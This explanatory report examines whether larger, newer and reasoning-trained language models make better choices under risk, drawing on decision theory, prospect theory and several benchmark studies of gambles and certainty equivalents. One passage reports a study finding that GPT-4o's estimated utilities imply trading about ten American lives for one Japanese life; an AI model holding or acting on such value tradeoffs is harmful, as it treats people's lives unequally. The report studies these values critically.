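# Does Greater Capability Improve or Worsen Decision-Making Under Risk in Large Language Models?

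## What counts as deciding well under risk?

Decision-making under risk means choosing between options when the outcomes are uncertain but the chooser knows or can estimate their probabilities. Buying insurance, picking a pension fund and accepting a bet are examples. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people make such choices and how they should. In the past few years, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now ask these models for advice on risky choices, and some models handle money as agents.

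Whether a choice under risk is good depends on what the outcomes are worth, and to whom, as well as on the arithmetic. Each generation of models has been better at mathematics and programming than the last, but these gains do not establish that each has also been better at choosing under risk.

### Pricing a gamble

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. The gamble has a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise pays nothing. The sure payment ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and each model faces each of the eleven versions 50 times. The tokens are the currency of an invented game and have no value outside it.

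The expected value (EV) of the gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A single play yields either 20 tokens or none, but over many plays the average would approach 10 tokens per play.

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of times the model takes the sure payment and finding the payment at which the curve crosses 50%. If the gamble pays 10 tokens on average, a chooser with a certainty equivalent of 7 is risk-averse and would give up three tokens of average payoff to avoid the risk. A chooser with a certainty equivalent of 10 is risk-neutral. One with a certainty equivalent of 12 is risk-seeking and would turn down a sure 11 tokens for the gamble. The risk premium is the certainty equivalent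 minus the expected value, as a percentage of the expected value.

| Certainty equivalent | Offered a sure 8 | Offered a sure 11 | Attitude | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | takes the 8 | takes the 11 | risk-averse | −30% |
| 10 | gambles | takes the 11 | risk-neutral | 0% |
| 12 | gambles | gambles | risk-seeking | +20% |

Many economists subtract the other way round, so that caution gives a positive premium, and Mikaelson and colleagues use both conventions in different places. In this report, a negative premium always means caution. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets a fitted certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because the test offers no amount in between. A value of 9.5 therefore already counts as risk-neutral on this scale.

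### Belief, value and rule

Expected value cannot be the whole standard. In 1713 the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described a game in which a fair coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Its expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would give up their savings to play. The usual remedy is to average over what the money is worth to the player instead of over the money. That average is expected utility:

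EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome x, and u(x) is a number for how much the outcome is worth to the chooser. If every token is worth as much as the last, expected utility and expected value rank all gambles alike. Otherwise they can come apart.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to recover u from choices. If 0 tokens have a utility of 0 and 20 tokens have a utility of 1, the coin flip between them has an expected utility of 0.5. For someone with a certainty equivalent of 7, u(7) is therefore 0.5, so the first seven tokens are worth as much to this person as the next thirteen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some such function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the conditions: the chooser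 can compare any two options; the preferences do not run in a circle; a small enough chance of even a very bad outcome can be worth taking; and features that two gambles share make no difference to the choice between them. These conditions do not specify which outcomes a person should prefer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides a risky decision on this theory into three parts: a probability function (the probabilities the chooser believes), a utility function (the value the chooser places on outcomes), and a norm for combining them (the rule of choice). For a language model, "belief" and "value" need only mean what its answers state or imply. Any one of the three parts can be flawed while the other two are sound, and the certainty equivalent alone does not show which. For example, three choosers could all have a certainty equivalent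 of 5 for the token gamble, but for different reasons.

The first chooser wrongly thinks the gamble wins one time in four. It values every token equally and maximises the average payoff, so it judges the gamble to be worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 tokens.

The second has the odds right but values tokens by their square root, so each extra token adds less utility than the last. The expected utility is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, which equals √5, the utility of 5 tokens.

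The third estimates the odds correctly and values the twentieth token as much as the first, but follows a more cautious rule that weights a gain of probability p by only p². Its price is therefore 0.5² × 20 = 5. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended rules of this general form, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility.

The problem states the odds, so the first chooser has made a mistake. The second has made one only if the tokens are for somebody else, such as a client who can use all twenty equally well. Philosophers disagree about the third chooser's rule, which orthodox theory forbids and Buchak permits. Cruder rules, such as looking only at the largest possible prize, have no such defenders. A chooser who follows that rule will gamble even when the alternative is a sure 15 tokens.

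Further questions would distinguish the three choosers. If the same gamble paid out on the other side of the coin, the first chooser, who thinks that side comes up three times in four, would price it at 15 tokens, while the others would stay at 5. If the losing payoff rose from nothing to 10 tokens, the second chooser's price would be about 14.6 and the third's would be 12.5. Experiments on language models seldom include such questions. Mikaelson and colleagues say they did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it puts on more of a good. They add that maximising the number of tokens is still strong evidence that a model is risk neutral, because there is no reason to think that tokens grow more valuable the more one has. That seems right, so the ambiguity mostly affects the cautious models.

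The division matters because greater capability may not affect all three parts the same way. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) use a coarser division between rational preferences (following expected utility) and rational beliefs (updating on evidence by the laws of probability). Among the models they tested, more capable ones tended to give more rational answers about beliefs but less rational answers about preferences, a difference that a single score for "rationality" would have hidden.

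### Preference and error

A certainty equivalent of 7 is not in itself a failure, because expected utility theory allows it if each extra token is worth suitably less to the chooser than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second cup less than the first, which is wrong about the second drinker.

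The diminishing value of money can also explain only a limited amount of caution. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse, at any level of wealth, a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, then that person must also refuse a flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum. No sensible person would refuse the second flip however large the prize. So when a model values a gamble over a few dollars at 30% less than its expected payoff, the diminishing value of money is a poor explanation. A cautious rule, or a habit picked up from human writing, is probably a better one.

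Other patterns of choice are errors by any standard. If the sure payment is 20 tokens, the gamble can at best match it, and half the time it pays much less. Choosing the gamble is therefore a mistake for anyone who prefers more tokens to fewer, however much they like risk, unless they are certain the coin will land in their favor.

Changing one's choice with the order of the options is another. Suppose a chooser offered the gamble or 9 sure tokens prefers whichever is listed first. Anyone who controls the order can charge a small fee to swap one for the other, reverse the list, and charge again to swap back. This adapts what philosophers call the money-pump argument, which they normally aim at circular preferences. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) score how consistent a model's choices are across orderings. They record how often the model picks a given option under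 each ordering, take the gap between the highest and lowest rates, average the gaps over all problems and subtract the result from 1. A model that picks the gamble 80% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second scores 0.5 on that problem.

A model that always gambles gets a perfect consistency score, so a perfect score does not show that its choices are good. A poor score, however, is a bad sign whatever the model's attitude to risk. The same study also compares each model with *economicus*, an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff, but a difference from this agent is harder to interpret. A chooser with a certainty equivalent of 7 accepts a sure payment between 7 and 10, whereas *economicus* gambles. Accepting may be a mistake, or it may be what a cautious client would want.

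### How people choose

People break the rules of expected utility in regular ways. The best-known description of these violations is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. One pair of their problems, which Bini and colleagues reuse for language models, illustrates the theory's main point. In the first, you have been given 1,000 on top of whatever you own and must choose between a 50% chance of winning 1,000 more and a sure gain of 500. Most people take the sure gain. In the second, you have been given 2,000 and must choose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Most people take the gamble.

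The two problems are the same. In both, the gamble leaves you 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal chances, and the sure option leaves you 1,500 richer. Someone who judges the options only by final wealth can't consistently prefer the sure option in one and the gamble in the other. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. The effect has held up, though not always as a full reversal. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a recent replication of a similar problem, found that 84% of people avoided risk over gains and 56% still did over losses.

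Under prospect theory, the pattern arises because people value changes from a reference point instead of final totals, and each further unit gained or lost matters less to them. Losses also matter more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. For example, a person who has just been given 10 tokens might be offered the chance to stake them all on a coin flip, double or nothing. The choice is between a sure 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20, just as in the earlier gamble. But if losses count double, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −5, and the person refuses it even though the average change in tokens is zero. People also distort probabilities under the theory, typically by giving small ones too much weight, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

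Prospect theory describes how people choose under risk, not how they should. Researchers still dispute whether that behaviour reflects preferences or confusion. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value sure payments that were presented like lotteries, and found the same distortions, often just as strong. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is error caused by complexity. A re-analysis of the data, *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*, attributes the result to the 75% of participants who got comprehension questions wrong. A language model that chooses as people do might therefore be copying their preferences or their mistakes, so the resemblance is not evidence that it decides well or badly.

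The dispute also affects how to interpret framing scores. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it picks an option among gains as often as it rejects the counterpart among losses. This standard suits an agent that maximises expected payoff, because its choices reverse when gains become losses. But it also gives a high score to anyone who avoids a gamble over gains and takes the matching gamble over losses, as people typically do, and a low score to anyone who is equally cautious about both. A low framing score is therefore weaker evidence of error than a low order score.

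### Knowing the odds

So far, the probabilities have been given. Outside the laboratory, the decision-maker usually has to estimate them. Some writers call only the first case "risk" and the second "uncertainty". Here "risk" covers both, as long as there is some basis for an estimate.

When a model estimates its own probabilities, the quality of its decisions depends partly on how accurate those estimates are. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, so a well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. An overconfident model expects to succeed more often than it does. Suppose a model can decline a task for a sure 10 tokens, or attempt it for 20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It estimates its chance of success at 70%, which makes the attempt worth 14 tokens on average, so it attempts the task. If its true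 success rate on such tasks is 40%, the attempt is worth only 8 tokens, and the model averages 2 tokens less than it would by declining, even though its values and decision rule are sound.

To an observer who knows the true odds, this model looks like a risk-seeker, because it keeps turning down a sure 10 for something worth 8. Only its stated confidence, set against its record, shows that it has misjudged itself. Calibration is not sufficient either. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks and announces 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and has no idea which tasks to decline. (How confident it ought to be before it attempts one depends on what a failure costs.)

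### What "more capable" can mean

Capability is general problem-solving ability, and developers raise it in several ways at once. They increase a model's size, which is its number of parameters, or adjustable values. They release new generations, which usually bring newer data and revised training along with any change in size. They also use reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, often by practicing on mathematics. Models with this training are called reasoning models, and those trained only to follow instructions and chat are called conversational models.

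Studies differ in how well they separate these. Ge and colleagues compare openly released models in pairs, such as an ordinary seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and its mathematical variant, which nearly isolates the effect of training. Bini and colleagues compare an older and a newer version from each company, then a smaller and a larger model of the newer version. Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes each, with built-in reasoning turned off. They could not do this in their tests of current leading models, because users cannot turn reasoning off in several of them.

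Commercial models are the hardest to interpret. Companies seldom publish the size of their best systems, and a label like "mini" gives only a rank within one family. When a new flagship chooses differently from its predecessor, the cause might be scale, data, reasoning training, or fine-tuning on human ratings, and comparing the two models gives little evidence of which. This hardly matters to a buyer choosing between products, but it matters a great deal when forecasting how the next model will behave.

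Greater capability might improve decisions under risk, with more accurate probabilities, fewer flips and a closer fit to what the user values. It might make models more risk-seeking, or more confidently wrong if their confidence grows faster than their accuracy. More than one of these could be true, for different tasks or different kinds of capability, and they are easy to confuse. For example, a model whose certainty equivalent for the token gamble rises from 7 to 10 accepts more gambles than before, but it has become risk-neutral rather than risk-seeking. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose tokens they are and whether a run of losses could put the player out of the game.

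## Do larger and newer models choose the higher expected value more often?

When a question states the odds and offers a choice between one gamble and one sure amount, newer models usually choose the higher expected value more often than older ones. Model size has a weaker and less consistent effect. Other researchers have reported nearly the opposite for well-known puzzles about preferences, on which the larger and newer models of 2023 and 2024 chose less rationally than smaller or older ones. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions researchers asked and in what they counted as a rational answer.

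### One gamble, fifteen models

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the 20-token gamble from the previous section to OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in nano, mini and full sizes. The full-size models went from cautious to close to neutral in newer versions. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. So GPT-4.1 would typically accept a sure 8 tokens instead of a gamble with an expected value of 10, and GPT-5.6 would not.

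A value of 9.49 indicates risk neutrality on this scale rather than slight caution, as the previous section explained. A model that maximises expected value scores about 9.5 if it takes the sure payment when the two options tie at 10 tokens. An equally risk-neutral model that always gambles in the tie would score 10.5.

The smaller models' results were more erratic. The nano models fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 by GPT-5.4, and someone looking only at them would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting more cautious. The mini models rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Mikaelson and colleagues call 10.02 risk-seeking, but on this scale it is as neutral as 9.5. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

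The newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues measured, in tokens, how much the certainty equivalent varied when they repeated the same prompt, and how far it moved when they changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the answer format. Both measures fell over the generations, with some irregularity at GPT-5.4 that the researchers could not explain. Within each generation, the larger models were steadier.

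Not all the leading models of 2026 are steady, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2 tokens under every variation. Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.95 tokens when the options were swapped, and by 1.46 when all eleven sure amounts were shown together instead of one at a time. The second shift is about three quarters of the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6. Opus 5 scored highest on every one of these measures of instability, so it is the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it in their text as the most stable.

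Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that neutrality and steadiness increased together because newer models more often calculate the expected value. The result of a calculation doesn't change with the wording, as an impression might. The effect of the format supports this explanation. Early models were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together, and when the prompt asked them to explain their thinking before answering. Both make it easier to work out that the gamble is worth 10 tokens and to compare that with the alternative. GPT-5.6 averaged 9.49 across all the formats, so it no longer needed these aids to be close to neutral.

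Newer models choose the higher expected value more often partly because they are more likely to act on it once they have calculated it. In a wider comparison of an older and a newer model from each of seven companies, the newer model chose the higher expected value more often in six cases. The exception was Zhipu's GLM. Most of the choices came with a realistic story, and the older models had usually calculated the expected value correctly before choosing against it because of the story.

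The token gamble is also an easy case because the odds are even, no loss is possible, and the amounts are small. Several leading models become cautious as the stakes grow.

### Nine models, with losses

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) used a more varied set of choices. The study mainly examined how models rate the feeling of winning or losing money, but it also had nine models choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts, with sums from £0.20 to £12. Some gambles offered a possible win, some a possible loss, and some both. When a gamble offered both, the sure amount was £0. Each model simulated 30 participants, who made 90 choices each. Many of the choices were close, because about half of the sure wins and losses were within 20% of the gamble's expected value.

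This table shows the share of trials on which each model took the gamble. A model that always chose the higher expected value would have 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the second.

| Model | Gamble has higher EV | Gamble has lower EV | EVs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
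| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

The clearest contrast is between OpenAI's two small models. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, took most of the good gambles but also more than half of the bad ones. GPT-5-nano, from 2025, was almost never wrong. Size is very unlikely to explain the difference, since GPT-5-nano is the smallest model of its generation.

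Among Meta's models, by contrast, the newer Llama 4 Maverick did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Maverick passed up two thirds of the gambles with the higher expected value. Its average rate of correct choice across good and bad gambles was about 55%, compared with about 76% for the older Llama and 50% for a coin flip. Maverick can make risk-neutral choices. In another test by Mikaelson and colleagues, the prompt included the gamble's expected value and a request for reasons, and Maverick's certainty equivalent stayed within 4% of that value. Marks and Vollberg asked for only the chosen option. Help with the arithmetic seems to matter a great deal, at least for this model.

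Eight of the nine models chose the sure option more often than not when the two expected values were equal, as GPT-5.6 tended to do in the token game. This is mildly cautious but does not lower the average payoff. The models showed little of the human aversion to losses. Marks and Vollberg estimated how heavily each model weighted losses against equal gains and got values from 0.88 to 1.59, while typical estimates for people are around 2.

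A model that scores high in one setting can score much lower in another. Kimi K2.5 accepted 73.9% of the good gambles and 26.1% of the bad ones when the prompt included its own earlier answers. GPT-5-nano's results hardly changed when the prompt included its earlier answers. Kimi was almost perfect on a differently worded task about buying stocks, with no earlier answers in the prompt.

### Classic puzzles

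Bini and colleagues tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave each model sixteen questions that psychologists had devised to expose errors in people, and asked each question 100 times. They counted an answer as human-like if it matched the error that most people make, as rational if it matched the standard theory, and as neither otherwise.

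Six of the questions test preferences. They include the pair of gambles from the previous section in which people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. Another comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, who found that people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of colours than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. One of the six tests impatience rather than risk. The other ten test beliefs, such as whether a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails.

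The more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences and more accurate answers to questions about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

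The pattern holds on average across the four companies. Newer models were 23 percentage points less likely than older models of similar size to give a rational answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give one about beliefs. Large models were 33 points less likely than smaller models of the same generation to give a rational answer about preferences, and 24 points more likely to give one about beliefs.

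The large models' answers varied a lot by question, which the averages don't show. On the pair of gains and losses, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the human pattern, while Llama 3 70B always gave the rational one. On a question about loss aversion, GPT-4 and Llama were always rational, and Claude and Gemini mostly were not. Ellsberg's question was the only one on which all four always answered as people do. Because there are just six questions, changing the category of one answer moves a model's score by a sixth. The comparison of sizes also has a weak point, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although it came out later and scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge.

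Two tasks with fresh data gave similar results. In the first, models saw a chart of a random series in which each value carries over part of the previous one, and forecast the next values. The smaller models' forecasts implied that highs and lows last longer than they do, which is also the usual human mistake. The larger models were about right one step ahead but made the same mistake five steps ahead. In the second task, models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much of 1,000 units to invest. The larger models' investments depended more on eye-catching price moves, which also sway people.

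### Why would better models choose more like people?

Bini and colleagues conjecture that developers increasingly train their advanced models on human ratings of answers, and that this may also teach the models human preferences. They also conjecture that larger models are better at finding the correct answer, where a question has one, because they have seen more data and can process it better.

The second conjecture is consistent with all the results so far, but the first is harder to reconcile with the later models. Developers kept training models on human ratings after 2024, yet the OpenAI models came to choose the higher expected value more often. If training on human ratings makes a model's choices in gambles more like people's, something in later training has had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

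The researchers also tried to correct the errors by adding one sentence that asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. The share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 on belief questions. These gains are small, given that the large models gave human-like answers to more than half of the preference questions. On three questions from prospect theory, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility was not reliably better than the single sentence. A summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.

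Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, give a likely reason why warning models against an error would lead them to make it more often, which is that models copy reports of human behaviour with little regard for what the reports mean. They invented two currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, and told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B that the two were equal in value but that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In other runs they swapped the names. The models then chose between a sure amount in one of the currencies and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

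When the sure amount was also 10, copying the human favourite did not reduce the expected value. In that case, 37.5% of the simulated participants copied it, taking the sure amount if it was in the favoured currency and the lottery if it was not. When the sure amount was only 5, copying halved the expected value, and the share fell to 17.0%.

In a second version, the prompt reported only that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies are equal. The models favoured the Tenit about as strongly as before, even though this choice doesn't show that people prefer the currency itself. In a further experiment, the prompt described how people had responded to a set of coin-toss bets. The models were more loss-averse when the prompt described loss-averse people than when it described people who sought out gains, and the number of people described, 10,583 or 43, made almost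 no difference.

GPT-4o still copied the behaviour when it was described as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the abstract of a scientific review that reports strong loss aversion in people. The model then weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times without an abstract. With an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, the figure was 1.04. These prompts included an instruction to use only the information provided, so some of the effect may come from following that instruction. The prompts about currencies and sample sizes had no such instruction, so they are better evidence of copying.

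Reports of human behaviour had less influence on GPT-4o when it judged all six bets at once and could compare them directly. They then affected its choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so that the bet was worth nothing on average. Similarly, early OpenAI models in the token game were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together. When GPT-4o judged the bets one by one, the reports had the most influence on a slightly favourable bet, with a $6 gain against a $5 loss. A model can therefore follow the human example even when doing so slightly lowers its expected winnings.

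### Consistency with a model's own values

The token game counts every token equally. A less strict test is whether a model's choices between gambles fit the values that the model itself puts on the outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Utility Engineering*, using openly released and commercial models of widely varying capability.

They began with a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and asked which it preferred. From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, with a bigger gap in utility meaning a more reliable preference. They then estimated the utility of lotteries over outcomes in the same way. If the model follows expected utility theory, the utility of a lottery should equal the expected utility of its possible outcomes.

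The error is the absolute difference between these two numbers, averaged over all the lotteries. Suppose a model's choices give $0 a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1. A 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.5. If the model's choices give it a utility of 0.3 instead, the error for that lottery is 0.2.

The error was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. This was true both for lotteries with stated odds and for uncertain events whose odds the model had to judge for itself, such as which party will win an election. For the uncertain events, the correlation between MMLU score and error was −0.68.

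A model can have a low error without maximising money. The previous section described a chooser who values tokens by their square root and so finds a sure 5 tokens as good as the 20-token gamble. Its error is zero because its choices match its own utilities exactly. Yet it would accept a sure 6 tokens in place of the gamble, whose expected value is 10 tokens, and Mikaelson and colleagues would record that as strong risk aversion. The chooser who squares the probability of winning also has a certainty equivalent of 5, but its error is not zero, because it gives the gamble a quarter of the utility of the full 20 tokens instead of half.

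Mazeika and colleagues test a model's rule for choosing and, indirectly, the beliefs that go into it, but they accept any values. Some of the values they found are hard to defend. For example, the utilities they estimated for GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A model with such values could still have a very low error on their test.

Less capable models also answer such questions less consistently. This makes their estimated utilities less precise, and imprecision alone would increase the error. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than a better rule. The finding about GPT models in the token game is ambiguous for the same reason, since those models became more consistent and more neutral at the same time.

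### Explaining the conflict

The models in these studies come from different years, which could explain some of the disagreement but not all of it. The newest models that Bini and colleagues tested date from 2024, and OpenAI's full-size models were still cautious as late as GPT-4.1, released in 2025. Perhaps models became more like people until about then, and more like calculators afterwards. But Mazeika and colleagues, who published in early 2025, tested models from much the same period as Bini's and found that the more capable ones were closer to expected utility.

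The kind of question probably matters more. Bini and colleagues used famous puzzles that many textbooks and articles discuss. Textbooks give the correct answer to a puzzle about beliefs and explain why the popular answer is wrong, but a puzzle about preferences often has no single correct answer, so they report what most people chose. A model that had learned this material well would become more accurate on beliefs and more human-like on preferences, which is what Bini and colleagues found. The experiments with Tenits and Tanas make this explanation more plausible because they show how readily models copy a reported choice. But it can't be the only reason larger models did better on beliefs, because they also made better forecasts of random series that they could not have seen before.

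The puzzles are also a poor guide to whether models choose the higher expected value, because the options in some of them have the same expected value. This is true of the sure option and the gamble in the pair about gains and losses. The question about small probabilities is similar. Kahneman and Tversky's original version offers a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 or a sure 5, then repeats the choice with losses, and the expected values are equal both times. A model that chooses only by expected value has no reason to prefer either option in such questions, and it may break the tie by choosing what people choose. Since copying people doesn't lower expected value here, one would expect it to be most common in these questions.

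The scoring adds to the difficulty because, for the pair about gains and losses, Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure option both times. A model that gambled both times would fall into the "neither" category, even though it would be just as consistent about its final wealth and expected utility theory permits a taste for risk. A model that simply maximised expected value could fall into any of the three categories, depending on how it broke ties. A model's certainty equivalent in the token game could therefore rise from 7.57 to 9.49 without the model becoming any more rational by Bini and colleagues' standard.

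These differences in standard also help explain why Bini and Mazeika reached opposite results, although both use expected utility theory. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how well the theory describes a model's choices over many ordinary lotteries. Bini and colleagues used questions that psychologists had designed to elicit choices that violate the theory. A model that chooses differently when the same money is described as a loss instead of a gain will fail Bini's test, but it may still do well on Mazeika's if none of the lotteries change the description in this way.

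The token game and the choices over small sums are the better evidence on whether newer models choose the higher expected value more often, because one option had a higher expected value in most of those trials. They suggest that newer models generally do, except for Meta's and Zhipu's. The evidence on size is weaker. Larger models were steadier in every OpenAI generation, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were close to neutral, and GPT-5-nano outperformed every larger model in its experiment.

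GPT-5-nano's success may be due more to its training than to its release date, since it is a reasoning model and GPT-4o-mini is a conversational one. Mikaelson and colleagues ran the token game on the OpenAI generations with built-in reasoning turned off. In that game, GPT-5.4 nano, a later model of the same size class as GPT-5-nano, had a certainty equivalent of only 7.06.

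## Does training for reasoning make choices more rational?

GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini differ in generation as well as in reasoning training, so either could explain the difference in their choices. Ge and colleagues gave the same gambles to 360 people and 20 models, including pairs of models of equal size from the same family, which come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training. The reasoning models usually took the option with the higher expected payoff, and the conversational models were much less reliable. Studies that used realistic questions instead of bare gambles have found a smaller advantage for reasoning, or none.

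### Three pairs of gambles

The whole experiment rests on three pairs of options. Where an option is a gamble, the other outcome is always zero.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | EV of A | EV of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | a sure 3,500 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also has a version in which the amounts are losses. Ge and colleagues varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation they asked for, and whether the model saw the odds or a list of past payoffs. This gave 324 questions, which each model answered ten times.

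The main benchmark is *economicus*, an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. It picks A, A and B for gains, and B, B and A for losses. For each question, the researchers recorded how often a model picked a given option, then correlated these rates with *economicus*'s choices. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The correlations for three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranged from 0.86 to 1. Those for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the study classes as conversational, were below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14. Models in the same group also made similar choices, regardless of which company had made them. Small changes to the opening words of the prompt did not remove the split between the groups.

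Ge and colleagues think the figure for people probably reflects the study's selection of gambles, which resemble classic problems where people depart from expected value. It does not mean that people choose almost at random. The researchers avoided exact copies of the classic problems so that models would be less likely to have memorised the answers, but pair 1 is a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with the amounts divided by 25.

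A high correlation across only three pairs is also weaker evidence of risk neutrality than it looks. Pair 2 is the only one with a sure option, and a chooser with a risk premium of −10% would value its gamble at 3,600 and take it, just as *economicus* does. The correlation also doesn't reflect how much expected payoff a mistake loses. For gains, the wrong choice loses 12.5% in pairs 2 and 3 but only about 1% in pair 1.

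Consistency can be judged without treating risk neutrality as the ideal. Reversing the order of the options often changed the conversational models' choices but hardly affected those of the reasoning models. People were closer to the reasoning models, although their score compares the choices of a group, so individual changes can cancel out.

### How reliably a model picks what it values more

To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with four adjustable numbers. Two of them describe tastes: how fast value grows with the amount of money, and how far the chooser distorts probabilities. The other two, one for gains and one for losses, measure how consistently the chooser picks the option it values more. The formula for this last part is

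P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where P(A) is the chance of choosing A, U is the value of an option to the chooser, and β is the consistency. Suppose that payoffs are rescaled so that 5,000 counts as 1, and that the chooser distorts nothing. The gamble in pair 2 is then worth 0.8 and the sure payment 0.7. With a β of 0.01, the chooser takes the gamble 50% of the time, as if tossing a coin. With a β of 27 it does so 94% of the time, and with 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, practically always.

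This table shows the fitted consistency for gains and then for losses.

| Chooser | Type | Stated odds | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | reasoning | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | conversational | 221 / 244 | 4.8 / 23 |
| DeepSeek Chat | conversational | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 |
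| GPT-4.1 | conversational | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | conversational | 27 / 42 | 2.6 / 14 |
| People | | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reasoning | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | conversational | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.5 |
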